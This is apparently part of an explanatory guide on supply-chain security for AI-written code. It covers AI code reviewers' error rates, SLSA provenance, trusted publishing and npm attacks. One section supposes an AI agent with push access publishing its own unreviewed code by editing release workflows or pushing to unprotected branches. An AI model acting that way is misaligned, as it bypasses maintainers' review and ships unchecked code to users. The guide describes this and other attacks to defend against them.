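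The reviewers may have done better than the table suggests. The stricter tests come from the official fixes, and for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the bug report may not have required what those tests check. The study also measured ordinary bugs and instructed the models not to reject a patch over security remarks, so a reviewer could have mentioned `/srv/data-old` as feedback and still approved the path check. For security patches written to deceive, Shen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an AI judge was right only 55.4% of the time on average.

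### Is it a second pair of eyes?

Suppose a human reviewer misses 50% of flaws and an AI reviewer misses 30%. The share that gets past both is

```
P(both miss) = P(human misses) × P(AI misses, given that the human missed)
```

Suppose a human reviewer misses 50% of flaws and an AI reviewer misses 30%. If their errors are independent, the AI misses 30% of the flaws that the human misses, so together they miss 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of all flaws. If the human misses every flaw that the AI misses, that 30% rises to 60%, and together they miss 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all flaws. The human then catches nothing that the AI doesn't.

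Sashiko's test measures the second factor directly, because all the bugs in it had got past human reviewers. Sashiko missed 46.4% of them. If human reviewers miss half of all bugs, the two together would miss 0.5 × 0.464, or about 23%. This assumes that bugs somebody later found and fixed resemble those nobody has found yet.

So an AI can add a good deal to a human review. A second AI review seems to add much less. The results from Shen and colleagues show how many wrong patches each model accepted at both medium and high effort:

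| Model | Accepted at medium | Accepted at high | Accepted at both | Expected at both if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 26 | 25 | 24 | 12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 33 | 27 | 25 | 16 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 35 | 28 | 24 | 18 |

Requiring both Opus reviews to pass would have stopped only one more wrong patch than the high-effort review alone. Repeating a review at the same setting may not help at all, since Opus gave the same verdict both times on all 20 patches it reviewed twice at high effort.

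Different models can also make the same errors. The researchers left three patches out of the main sample by mistake and later had all three models review them at every effort level. The models accepted the patch in all 27 reviews, although two of the three patches were wrong. Every reviewer was a Claude model, and other companies' models might have disagreed more. Some flaws may also be hard for anyone to see.

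The patches came from at least ten different agents, so these figures don't isolate the case in which one model both writes and reviews a patch. There are reasons to expect more overlap in that case. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models tend to favour their own answers when judging. They also found that Opus remembered many of Django's official fixes from its training. When such a memory influenced a review, Opus accepted 71% of wrong patches, and 46% otherwise. Harder patches might explain that gap, but if memory is the cause, a model that wrote a patch from a half-remembered fix could approve it for the same reason.

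Using a different company's model as the reviewer is an easy precaution, but models that make different errors also produce conflicting review comments, as the SquashFS dispute shows.

### Should an AI's approval count?

Kernel developers have mostly argued about how to use AI comments in review, rather than whether AI should approve patches. *The role of LLMs in patch review* (Alden, 2026) reports that Morton proposed requiring developers who submit memory-management patches to respond to Sashiko's comments. Stoakes and other maintainers objected. In a reply to Sashiko's announcement, Stoakes had called the tool "a bit premature" for that part of the kernel until it produced fewer false alarms, but expected it to improve enough. Linus Torvalds defended AI tools in July during a dispute that Sashiko had set off. *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*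 (Ferreira, 2026) quotes him calling AI "clearly a useful" tool. Neither Morton's proposal nor Torvalds's defense would let Sashiko approve a patch, and the kernel's rules still make a person responsible for each one.

GitHub goes further by letting a project count Copilot's approval towards the required number. The main argument for this is that reviewers are scarce. Gushchin and Brewer say that reviewing code, rather than writing it, has always limited how fast large open-source projects develop. Wu and colleagues cite a figure that 55% of kernel patches received no response over the past year. An AI review is an improvement for a patch that nobody would otherwise read.

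SLSA takes the opposite position at its highest source level, which requires two humans to agree to a change. The Django results support that caution. About 16.7% of the agents' Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stricter ones. Out of 1,000 such patches, 167 would be wrong, and Opus at medium effort would accept about 79 of those and reject about 48 correct ones. It would remove more than half of the wrong patches if used as an extra check before human review, but if it were the only reviewer, the 79 would enter the project without human review.

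The case for replacing the human reviewer depends on how many flaws people catch that the AI would miss. In the earlier example, removing the human lets no more flaws through if the two reviewers' errors overlap completely, but raises the share of missed flaws from 15% to 30% if their errors are independent. Sashiko's test can't measure this overlap because it contains no flaws that people caught.

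A project could measure how often an AI reviewer misses real flaws by collecting old pull requests in which a reviewer stopped one, running the AI on the original versions, and counting how many it approves. Until then, it makes sense to limit AI approval to changes that are easy to undo, such as documentation. Limiting it to small changes would be less safe, since the path-check patch replaces a single line.

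## Build provenance and the SLSA build levels

Suppose the file server's `main` branch still holds the safe `commonpath` test, and two people approved it. They approved the source code, but users download a package. Dana might build that package on a laptop with an unfinished experiment in the folder, or a thief with her registry password might upload something else. An attacker published a version of The Great Suspender, a browser extension, that didn't come from its purported source. According to SLSA, the malicious version of a small dependency in the event-stream attack on JavaScript users had no matching change in its source code.

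Build provenance lets users detect such a mismatch. How much they can rely on the provenance depends on how well the build service protects it and on what they compare it with.

### Inside the record

Attestations usually use a format from in-toto, a supply-chain security framework hosted at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. The format puts the subject (the hash) and the predicate (the claim) in a signed envelope. The predicate can be almost anything, such as a vulnerability scan or a list of components. For build provenance, SLSA specifies what the predicate must contain.

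DeHamer (2023), in *feat*, gives a complete example from an npm test package. The file server's record would look much like it. These are its main fields, in a simplified layout with shortened hashes and added comments:

```
subject:                                 # the package
  name:        fileserver.tar.gz
  sha256:      9c41e7...

builder.id:    GitHub Actions, GitHub-hosted machine    # who built it
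buildType:     GitHub Actions workflow, version 1

externalParameters:                      # what the requester chose
  repository:  github.com/example/fileserver
  ref:         main
  path:        .github/workflows/release.yml

resolvedDependencies:                    # what the build fetched
  gitCommit:   c07be2...                 # the exact source
```

The `subject` ties the record to one file. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, only the hash counts for matching, so a renamed copy of the package still matches. SLSA lets the build's own steps report this hash, even at the highest level. A build in another repository could therefore falsely claim to have produced the real `fileserver.tar.gz`, but the record would still name that other repository. The build could also get the same record without a false claim, by copying the existing file and outputting it.

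`externalParameters` lists the values that someone outside the platform could choose. SLSA treats these values as untrusted because an attacker can request a build with any values, so the user has to check them. The list should be short, because a list of every build command would change from release to release and nobody would know the correct value. It's better to keep the commands in a file in the repository and list only the file's location. `buildType` specifies how the user's software should interpret the parameters.

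The branch name `main` points to a different commit after every merge, so `resolvedDependencies` records the exact commit. It can also list the libraries and tools that the build downloaded, but SLSA requires only a best effort to list them, even at Level 3. DeHamer's example lists only the source commit. A genuine record can therefore omit a compromised library that went into the package.

`builder.id` identifies the whole build platform, including its hardware and the people who run it. Users should accept only specific pairs of signer and builder. GitHub can sign for GitHub Actions, for example, but not for Google Cloud Build. The optional `invocationId` identifies the individual run, which helps an investigator find its logs.

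### Three build levels

SLSA's *Build* overview defines three levels above zero, each of which includes the requirements of the one below:

| Level | Main requirement | What it stops, if users verify the record | Whom the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The platform generates provenance, which may be incomplete and unsigned | Mistakes, such as building a release from a commit that isn't in the official repository | Everyone who could alter the package or the record |
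| 2 | A hosted platform runs the build, then generates and signs the provenance | Changes to the package or the record after the build | The platform, and every developer who can influence the build |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds from one another and from its signing secret | Tampering during the build by other builds, stolen accounts or project insiders | The platform and its administrators |

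At Level 1, if somebody alters a package but not its provenance record, a user can detect the change because the hash no longer matches. An attacker can get around this check by writing a new record, which the signature at Level 2 prevents.

Level 2 also requires some protection against developers who try to falsify the record through the build, but sets no minimum strength for it. This protection is meant to deter people with something to lose, such as an employee who might be fired. Level 3 is for attackers whom it wouldn't deter.

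No level protects against a dishonest administrator of the build platform. The SolarWinds attackers compromised the platform itself. A Level 3 platform should be harder to compromise in that way, but users still have to decide whether to trust its operator, and they may have little evidence to judge by. SLSA lets operators assess themselves or hire an auditor, and the evidence they give an auditor doesn't have to be public.

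### What Level 3 demands

A Level 3 platform has to guarantee five things, even for two builds of the same project:

- A build cannot reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- Builds that run at the same time cannot influence one another, for example by changing each other's memory.
- A build cannot leave anything behind that affects a later one. Each build starts in a fresh environment, which the platform then discards.
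- A build cannot put false entries into a cache that another build uses. The package has to come out the same with or without the cache.
- The platform doesn't let anyone influence a build remotely unless it lists every such interaction in `externalParameters`.

A build cache stores results from earlier builds so that later builds can reuse them. In SLSA's example, an attacker builds a file called `auth.cc` with a compiler option that replaces the permission check `CheckAuth` with `true`. If the platform labels cached results only with the hash of the source file, the next legitimate build reuses the attacker's result for `auth.cc`. The source is clean and the provenance lists the right commit, but the program no longer checks permissions. To prevent this, the platform can include the compiler and its options in the label and keep builds from writing to the cache directly.

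The platform must keep the signing secret in a secure system that only the build service's account can use, away from the machine that runs the project's build steps. The platform's control plane, which starts builds and issues provenance, must generate or verify every provenance field except the package's name and hash. The external parameters must be complete at this level, but completeness is optional at lower levels.

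These rules protect a build from outside interference, but they don't stop the build itself from doing something unsafe. A Level 3 build may download a script from the internet and run it. The first draft of SLSA had a fourth level that required builds to use only fixed dependencies. The SLSA project is considering some of that level's requirements for a future version.

### Reaching Levels 2 and 3 on GitHub

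For Level 2, Dana adds a step to her release workflow, gives it the package's path and runs the workflow on GitHub's own machines. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* explains that GitHub then creates the provenance and signs it through Sigstore.

This doesn't reach Level 3, because the signing step runs on the same virtual machine as the rest of the job. Engineer in Tokyo's *Understanding GitHub Artifact Attestations* points out that a malicious build step might obtain the temporary private key and sign a false record. Sigstore limits the damage because its certificate also contains the repository, commit and workflow, which come from GitHub's token and can't be changed by the build steps. GitHub's verification tool checks the certificate against the user's expectations and doesn't need the SLSA record.

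Some people call this combination "Level 2+", but it has gaps. A thief could use the stolen key to sign a harmful package during the certificate's 10-minute lifetime, and the certificate would correctly name the file server's repository. The certificate also omits values that a person enters when starting a workflow by hand, so an attacker could use one to alter the build without leaving a trace in the trusted part of the record. GitLab's *SLSA provenance specification*, by contrast, includes build variables among the external parameters.

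For Level 3, Dana moves the build and the signing into a reusable workflow, which other workflows can call. GitHub gives instructions for this setup. As Engineer in Tokyo explains, the jobs in a reusable workflow run on separate virtual machines, which isolates them from the main workflow. Files have to pass between the machines, so the setup is more awkward to use.

GitHub says reusable workflows "can" provide the necessary isolation, but whether they do depends on how they are configured. SLSA notes that on GitHub, workflows with different triggers can share a cache, a weakness that attackers exploited in May 2026. A reusable workflow that restores a shared cache would presumably still fail Level 3. Users also have to trust whoever controls the reusable workflow. If the workflow is in the file server's own repository, anyone who can change the workflow file can change the build, so it is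 safer to keep it in a separate repository with its own reviewers.

### Does the record match what I require?

A user who wants to install the file server makes these checks, preferably through software:

1. **Signature.** She checks it against keys she already trusts. This rejects a record that someone edited after the build, for instance to replace the name of a fork (a copy of the repository under someone else's control) with the official name.
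2. **Hash.** She compares the package's hash with the one in `subject`. This rejects an altered package that comes with another package's genuine record.
3. **Builder.** She looks up the signer and builder in her own list, which gives the highest level she trusts each builder to reach. In SLSA's sample list, one builder claims Level 3, but the user credits it with only Level 2.
4. **Repository and branch.** This rejects packages built from a fork, or from an unprotected `experimental` branch of the official repository.
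5. **Other parameters.** This rejects a package from `debug.yml` when she expected `release.yml`. Her software should also refuse any parameter it doesn't recognise.

The first two checks show only that some provenance exists for this package. A doctored package that an attacker built on GitHub from a fork would pass both. It would also pass the third, because the builder is the expected one. It would fail only at the fourth check, when the user compares the repository with the one she requires.

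GitHub's tool makes some of these checks only on request. According to GitHub's *gh attestation verify*, the user has to name either a repository or its owner. The last three options below are voluntary:

```
gh attestation verify fileserver.tar.gz \
  --repo example/fileserver \
  --source-ref refs/heads/main \
  --signer-workflow example/builders/.github/workflows/build.yml \
  --deny-self-hosted-runners
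```

If she gives only the owner, the tool accepts a package from any of the owner's repositories, including a forgotten test project. If she names the repository, the tool still accepts a package built from any of its branches. Agents often push their work to a branch of the official repository before anyone reviews it. If a workflow builds and attests packages from every branch, the agent's unreviewed code gets provenance with the right repository and the right builder. She can use the `--source-ref` option to specify the expected branch, and the tool will then reject that package. A project can also avoid the problem by following GitHub's advice not to attest routine test builds.

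`--signer-workflow` names the reusable workflow, so it distinguishes a Level 3 build from one that Dana's ordinary workflow signed. `--deny-self-hosted-runners` rejects packages built on machines outside GitHub's control.

After these checks, the user knows how the package was built and uses a policy to decide whether that is good enough. The policy might require Build Level 3, a source attestation showing that two people reviewed the commit, and a recent vulnerability scan, so a package with an accurate record can still fail.

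### Where the expected values come from

Few users know offhand which repository and workflow a package should come from. SLSA describes three ways to establish this. The user's software can accept the first version it sees and raise an alert if a later one comes from somewhere else, which works unless the first version was already bad. The project can publish the expected values, ideally requiring two people to approve any change, because an attacker who could add a fork to the list could get packages built from that fork accepted. Or the software can get the expected repository from the package's name, as in the Go programming language, where the name is the repository's address.

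The registry can make the checks when a project uploads a package. SLSA recommends this wherever possible because it protects every user. Checks at upload don't help if someone compromises the registry or alters the package on its way to the user, so a careful user checks again at installation. A third party can also monitor published packages, but people may install a bad package before the monitor raises an alarm.

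### Verification summaries

A program may depend on hundreds of packages, and checking every record for each of them takes a lot of work. A verification summary attestation (VSA) lets someone else do it. A verifier that the user trusts, such as the registry, examines the evidence and signs a short result. In the same simplified layout, the main part might read:

```
verifier:            registry.example/verifier
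resourceUri:         registry.example/fileserver/2.4.0
policy:              registry.example/policy
verifiedLevels:      Build Level 3
verificationResult:  PASSED
dependencyLevels:    9 at Level 3, 3 at Level 2, 1 at Level 1
```

The user still checks the signature, the package's hash, the verifier's identity, the result and the level. She also has to compare `resourceUri` with the address of the package she requested. Otherwise, every other check would pass even if an attacker uploaded a malicious package under another name, got a genuine summary for it, and served both in place of the package she requested.

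The last field counts the file server's dependencies at each level, because the file server's own level doesn't reflect theirs. In this example, one of the 13 reaches only Level 1. If the field is missing, the verifier makes no claim about dependencies, whereas an empty list means there are none.

Summaries also let a company keep its build details private, for example to conceal a supplier's name or an unannounced security fix. But users then can't examine the evidence themselves. An attacker or dishonest employee who controls the verifier can issue a passing summary for anything.

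### Rebuilding the package

Provenance contains what the build platform recorded. If someone poisoned the cache, the provenance may still list the correct commit and workflow for a bad package. A more direct test is to build the same commit again elsewhere and compare the results.

This comparison works only if the build is reproducible. Even a build timestamp stored in the package can make otherwise identical outputs differ. In SLSA, a build is "verified reproducible" when two or more independent platforms have confirmed the result. A well-designed verified reproducible system can meet every Build level, but SLSA doesn't require one, partly because some builds are hard to make reproducible.

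The rebuilders have to be truly independent. If they all run the same software and it has a flaw that a build request can trigger, one attacker can compromise them all, and their packages will still match. Independent rebuilding is harder for closed-source software because the owner has to either share the code with outsiders or pay for several separate build systems.

Rebuilders can help even when the files don't match exactly. Some publish their own packages, and a user who installs one avoids any tampering on the original project's build platform but has to trust the rebuilder instead. Rebuilders all start from the same source and often use the same dependencies, so malicious code in the source or a shared dependency ends up in all their packages.

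### A flawless record for the path-check patch

Suppose the maintainers have merged the agent's `startswith` patch, and Dana's reusable workflow builds the release at Level 3. All the user's checks succeed, and a rebuilder gets an identical file. The server still returns `/srv/data-old/keys`, because the platform built exactly what was in the repository.

The record also doesn't show that an agent wrote the line. Its required fields cover the package, build type, external parameters and builder, but not the code's author. SLSA defines source code as something that people directly wrote or reviewed, and doesn't trace a package further back than that. An agent's patch fits this definition if Lee reviewed it, but arguably not if nobody read it. The build platform can't detect whether anyone read a patch, so it treats both commits alike.

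A platform may add its own fields, such as SLSA's example `examplebuilder_isCodeReviewed`. Under SLSA's guidance, deleting an added field should never turn a rejection into an acceptance. A field that marks code as AI-written would go against this guidance if users rejected packages because of it, because deleting the field would get the package accepted. It would be safer to add a field that confirms human review and reject packages that lack it. The platform would still have to get that information from the source host, because the build process doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the code.

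Provenance becomes more useful once somebody discovers the flaw. The project can use the commit hash in each release's record to identify which packages contain the `startswith` line and tell users which versions to replace. An investigator can follow the same hash to the commit and, if Copilot's cloud agent wrote it, to the session log.

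## Trusted publishing to package registries

Provenance describes how a package was built, but a registry also has to decide whose uploads to accept. For years most projects relied on an upload token, a long password that a program sends with the package. A developer creates the token on the registry's website and keeps it on a laptop or in the settings of a CI service.

Anyone who copies a project's registry token can release a new version under the project's name from any computer, without touching its repository. According to PyPI, a thief can keep using an ordinary token until the owner notices and revokes it. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains that a thief could use an npm token that skips two-factor authentication (2FA) to create more tokens or add a maintainer. Revoking the stolen token would then not have locked the thief out.

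Stolen credentials also let malware spread from one project to the next. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports that the Shai-Hulud worm compromised 195 npm packages in September 2025, and that the attackers published more than 500 malicious versions.

### From a workflow's identity to an upload token

Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with one that the registry issues during each release. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* describes the exchange, which for the file server would go like this:

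1. Dana registers a "trusted publisher" on PyPI. She enters the owner `example`, the repository `fileserver` and the workflow `release.yml`. PyPI also stores the permanent ID number of the owner's GitHub account.
2. A release starts the workflow, which asks GitHub for an OIDC token. GitHub issues one only if the workflow file contains the permission `id-token: write`.
3. The workflow sends this token to PyPI. Its claims, or signed fields, include the repository, the owner's ID and the workflow.
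4. PyPI checks GitHub's signature and looks for trusted publishers that match the claims.
5. If it finds a match, PyPI returns an upload token that lasts 15 minutes. The token works for every PyPI project that has registered the same publisher.
6. The workflow uploads the package with that token.

PyPI issues its own tokens instead of accepting GitHub's directly, partly because its tokens begin with `pypi-`. The prefix lets GitHub find leaked tokens in public repositories so that PyPI can revoke them automatically.

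npm's *Trusted publishers* says that the short-lived tokens "cannot be extracted or reused", which goes too far. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that an attacker who intercepts an OIDC token can exchange it for upload tokens until it expires. Trusted publishing leaves no token in storage to steal and gives a thief much less time, but an attacker who controls the workflow can simply request a new token.

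### Which claims the registry checks

For a project on GitHub, PyPI and npm check these details:

| Detail | Does the registry check it? |
|---|---|
| Owner and repository name | Always |
| Workflow filename | Always |
| Permanent ID | PyPI checks the owner's; npm now ties a new configuration to the repository's identity at its first successful release |
| Deployment environment | Only if the project registers one |
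| Branch or tag | No, but the project can restrict it through the environment |

On GitHub, a deployment environment is a named set of rules that a job must satisfy before it runs. A project can use one to require human approval.

The workflow check covers only the file's name, so if someone replaces `release.yml` with a different workflow of the same name, the new one also passes. When one workflow calls another, npm checks the name of the calling workflow, even if the publish command is in the called one. On GitLab, the claims identify only the top-level pipeline file, so any job in that pipeline can get a valid token.

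Until 2026, npm checked only the repository's name and ignored the permanent IDs in GitHub's tokens. If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, a stranger could often register the old name, add a workflow with the right filename and publish the package. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that the security firm Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages and demonstrated the attack on a package of its own. The release had valid provenance naming the attacker's repository, which had the old name, so a user who still expected that name would presumably have accepted it.

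Bloom reported the flaw in June, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. A new configuration now expires unless the project uses it to publish within 48 hours. GitHub didn't say whether it had also tied older configurations to permanent IDs, and nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw. PyPI has a similar gap for GitLab projects, because it checks the name of the user or group but not a permanent ID.

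### Permission to upload is not provenance

Trusted publishing decides who may upload a package, but it doesn't check whether someone altered the package before the upload. A project can have trusted publishing without provenance, or provenance without trusted publishing:

- **Provenance without trusted publishing.** npm has supported provenance since 2023, two years before trusted publishing. A workflow could attach provenance and still upload with a stored token.
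- **Trusted publishing without provenance.** npm creates no provenance for releases from CircleCI or from private repositories, and any project can switch it off.

The attestations also differ between registries. According to Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026), npm attaches SLSA build provenance and a separate statement that npm published the version. PyPI's usual attestation records only which trusted publisher uploaded the file, so a user who wants the build parameters also needs a SLSA record.

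### PyPI, RubyGems, npm and crates.io

PyPI coined the term "trusted publishing" in *Introducing 'Trusted Publishers'* (2023), and other registries followed. Rust's registry, crates.io, credited PyPI as its inspiration in the Rust Project's *crates.io* (2025). The table combines the registries' documentation with Nesbitt's survey, which is the source for RubyGems, the Ruby registry.

| Registry | Launch | Supported services | Attestations |
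|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | April 2023 | GitHub Actions, GitLab, Google Cloud, ActiveState; CircleCI in preview | Automatic with PyPI's standard GitHub publishing action |
| RubyGems | December 2023 | GitHub Actions | Automatic from GitHub Actions in the RubyGems 4.1 series |
| npm | July 2025 | GitHub Actions, GitLab; CircleCI since April 2026 | Automatic for public packages from public repositories on GitHub or GitLab |
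| crates.io | July 2025 | GitHub Actions; GitLab added later | None announced at launch |

The CircleCI entry for PyPI comes from CircleCI's *Publish to PyPI using OIDC trusted publishing*. npm's trusted publishing works only on machines that the CI service hosts, so companies can't yet use it from their own build machines. On crates.io, a project has to publish its first release by hand.

Swift's package manager has no trusted publishing. On 30 November, Braden (2026, *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM*) proposed adding it and noted that the package manager supports only long-lived registry credentials.

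Setting up trusted publishing doesn't automatically disable old tokens. In the 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python package, attackers uploaded some malicious releases with a leaked token, even though the project had a release workflow that produced attestations. To block uploads with tokens on npm, a project has to select "Require two-factor authentication and disallow tokens". According to *crates.io development update*, crates.io now has a similar "Trusted Publishing Only" mode. crates.io also blocks two GitHub workflow triggers, `pull_request_target` and `workflow_run`, for security.

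A project can also remain exposed to unauthorized releases after a maintainer leaves. PyPI attaches trusted publishers to projects, so removing a maintainer doesn't remove the publishers they registered. The remaining maintainers have to check the project's list of publishers.

### npm's limits on older tokens

npm has restricted stored tokens in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | New tokens with write access last 7 days by default and 90 at most |
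| December 2025 | npm revokes all "classic" tokens, its older long-lived kind; a developer's login now lasts two hours |
| July 2026 | Tokens that skip 2FA can no longer change maintainers, tokens or trusted publishers |
| September 2026 | Projects can create tokens that submit a package for approval but can't publish it directly |
| January 2027 (target) | Tokens that skip 2FA lose direct publishing |

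GitHub announced the shorter lifetimes in *Strengthening npm security* (2025) and reported the December change in *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). A project that can't use trusted publishing can still automate its releases, but someone has to replace the token at least every 90 days. After the January change, a person will also have to approve each release the workflow submits with the token.

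### Staged publishing

npm introduced that approval step in May 2026. As GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes, the workflow runs `npm stage publish`, which uploads the finished package to a queue. Nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with 2FA. An OIDC token can submit a package but can't approve one, so a compromised workflow can't complete the release alone. npm also scans the package for malware before it enables the approval button.

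GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends that trusted publishers only stage packages. New configurations have done this by default since September 2026, but those created before 20 May kept direct publishing, so older projects have to change their settings and workflows to follow the recommendation.

An npm package can have up to ten trusted publishers, and npm accepts an upload if it matches any of them. If nine can only stage packages but the tenth was mistakenly left able to publish directly, an attacker can use the tenth to bypass the staging queue.

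Staging also doesn't cover distribution tags, the labels such as `latest` that determine which version npm installs by default. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that a stage-only token can still move them. If the file server were on npm and Dana had released a fix for the `startswith` flaw, a thief with such a token could point `latest` back to the flawed version without publishing anything. Trusted publishers can move tags only if the project turns on that permission, according to GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026).

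### When an agent can change the release

With trusted publishing, anyone who can change a repository may also be able to publish from it. Posit's *Trusted publishing*, a guide for a different publishing service, warns that anyone who can push to an authorised repository can in practice publish from it. The same applies to an agent with push access.

If merging into `main` starts the file server's release, an agent that can merge can publish its own code without editing the workflow. PyPI's check of the repository and workflow would pass, because the normal release process ran.

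Blocking merges isn't enough if the agent can push to another branch and edit workflow files. It can change `release.yml` on its own branch so that a push there starts a release. The repository and filename still match, and PyPI doesn't check the branch, so the agent's unreviewed code could reach users without entering `main`. Requiring the administrators to review changes in `.github/` wouldn't stop this, because that rule applies when someone merges the change, after the workflow has run.

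A protected release environment can close both routes. Dana creates one called `release`, names Lee and Kim as required reviewers, and limits it to `main`. She then has to do two things:

- Add `environment: release` to the publishing job, so that GitHub holds the job until a reviewer approves it.
- Enter `release` in the trusted publisher's settings on PyPI, so that PyPI rejects tokens from jobs outside that environment.

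Without the second step, the agent could delete the `environment` line from the workflow and publish without asking anyone. With both steps in place, the outcome depends on the agent's permissions:

| The agent can | No release environment | Protected environment, also registered on PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Open pull requests from a fork | An ordinary pull-request workflow can't get a token | Same |
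| Push to a branch and edit workflows | Can publish from its branch | GitHub blocks the job, because the branch isn't `main` |
| Merge into `main` | Can publish | The release waits for Lee or Kim |
| Administer the repository | Can publish | Can bypass the approval by default |

GitHub's *Deployments and environments* lists the settings that determine how strong this approval is. A project can name up to six reviewers, but only one has to approve. It can also stop administrators from bypassing the rules and stop whoever started a release from approving it. As with pull requests, GitHub might not connect Dana with a release that an agent starts for her, so it is safer to leave her off the reviewer list.

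Price can keep private projects from using required reviewers. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, they are available for public repositories on all current plans, but the Free, Pro and Team plans don't include them for private ones.

PyPI also recommends building the package in one job and publishing it in another. An agent's change to a build script or a dependency then runs in a job that has no access to the OIDC token. The change can still put bad code in the package, but it can't use the token to upload a different file. If only the publishing job needs approval, Lee can inspect the finished package before allowing the upload.

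The Zope Foundation, which maintains a family of Python web tools, added a `pypi` environment to all its active repositories in May 2026. In its guide *Other topics*, the foundation tells maintainers of new repositories to name the teams or people who must approve a release.

On npm, staging gives stronger protection against an agent with broad access to GitHub. An agent that administers the repository may be able to remove the environment's rules, but it can't approve a staged package without a maintainer's npm login and second factor. The maintainer also approves the exact file users will install, whereas an environment approval only lets a job continue. The maintainer still has to look for the `startswith` line, because npm's malware scan is unlikely to flag an ordinary-looking path check.

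## Malicious packages that carried valid provenance

Between May and September 2026, attackers repeatedly published malware on npm with valid provenance from the victims' own repositories. These were attacks on build pipelines, not faults in AI-written code. They matter to anyone who relies on provenance because npm accepted the packages and their provenance records passed the usual checks.

The best-documented victims are TanStack, Red Hat and the smaller project `@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen`. All three attacks used versions of Mini Shai-Hulud, malware that steals developers' credentials and uses them to infect more packages. Microsoft (2026) describes a similar attack on the AsyncAPI project in July, and *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another in September.

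### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack maintains JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes. Tanner Linsley's postmortem for TanStack, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, found that three separate protections had failed and that the attacker hadn't stolen an npm token.

One TanStack workflow, which measured the size of the built packages, ran code from outsiders' pull requests where that code could affect the project's other builds. Outsiders' code should run without the project's privileges. GitHub normally holds a newcomer's workflows until a maintainer approves them, but the trigger this workflow used skips that step.

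One build also shouldn't be able to influence another. The attacker's code put altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used. The size-measuring job had read-only permissions, but those don't apply to the cache. The attacker then removed the changes from the pull request and closed it about 40 minutes after opening it, but the altered files stayed in the cache.

Only the release step should be able to publish. In the TanStack attack, a maintainer merged two unrelated, legitimate changes nearly eight hours after the attacker altered files that the release workflow used. Each merge started the workflow, which loaded the altered files. The malware in them took the workflow's identity token and uploaded packages straight to npm. The project's tests failed in both runs, so the normal publishing step never ran. TanStack's security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), adds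 that the attacker never modified the publishing workflow.

The resulting attestations listed the right repository, workflow and branch. According to SLSA, nobody could have told them apart from those on legitimate packages.

The attacker's commit carried the author name "claude" and an invented GitHub address. Anthropic's model had nothing to do with that identity.

The worm went on to infect more than 170 packages, including some from other organisations. The attack also reached the GitHub environment of Grafana Labs, a monitoring company, but not its customers' production systems, according to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

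### Level 2 or Level 3?

According to SLSA's analysis, the TanStack packages' signatures were valid, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only SLSA Build Level 2, which doesn't require isolated builds. At TanStack, an outsider's build could alter a cache that the release build used, and code inside the release build could reach the identity that signs provenance. A Level 3 platform has to prevent both. Many reports incorrectly said the packages had Level 3 attestations, including HeroDevs' *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), published two days after the attack.

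SLSA concludes that a platform with Level 3 isolation would have blocked this route. SLSA has an interest in defending its specification, but the rule against poisoned caches predates the attack, so the argument doesn't depend on hindsight.

The analysis also concedes several limits:

- SLSA doesn't assess whether a workflow's triggers are safe or its permissions too broad. The mistake that let the attacker in was therefore outside its scope.
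- Level 3 shows that the platform faithfully turned the source code into a package. It doesn't show that the source or the build instructions were well-intentioned.
- An attacker who controls the code running inside a trusted builder, on the expected branch, can still get provenance that meets a user's policy.

If TanStack's builds were reproducible, an independent rebuild could also have exposed the attack, since a rebuilder wouldn't have shared the project's cache.

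### Red Hat and the one-second branch

On 1 June, malicious versions of Red Hat packages appeared on npm. The company's final account, *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), reports that malware in a VS Code extension had compromised a GitHub account. The attacker used that account to put malicious code into 32 packages. These were libraries for one of Red Hat's web consoles, and the company found no compromised versions in its products.

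BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) uses GitHub's activity records and Sigstore's public log to reconstruct how the code got through the release process, which Red Hat's account doesn't explain. The attacker left the protected `main` branch alone and pushed a counterfeit release workflow to temporary branches, some of which existed for only about a second. npm accepted the packages because the counterfeit workflow had the right filename and npm doesn't check the branch.

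A protected release environment would have stopped this. BoostSecurity couldn't see the project's settings, but infers that the project hadn't required one because npm accepted uploads from arbitrary branches. Red Hat says only that it "corrected the push protection infrastructure", which is too vague to confirm or rule out that inference.

Anyone who read the provenance closely could have detected the attack. For one malicious package, it listed the branch as `oidc-61fff775`, so a user who required packages to come from `main` would have rejected the package.

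### A comment that published a package

The `@7nohe` package generates code for fetching data from web services. *Mini Shai-Hulud hits openapi-react-query-codegen* reports roughly 150,000 downloads a week. On 28 August an attacker published ten malicious versions in about 20 minutes.

*@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow* (Sharma, 2026) is the closest thing to a first-hand account. Sharma's firm, StepSecurity, ran the malicious versions on isolated machines. A workflow in the project published a pull request's code when someone requested it in a comment, without checking whether that person belonged to the project. An outsider opened two pull requests and used such comments to publish their code, without needing any maintainer's password or token.

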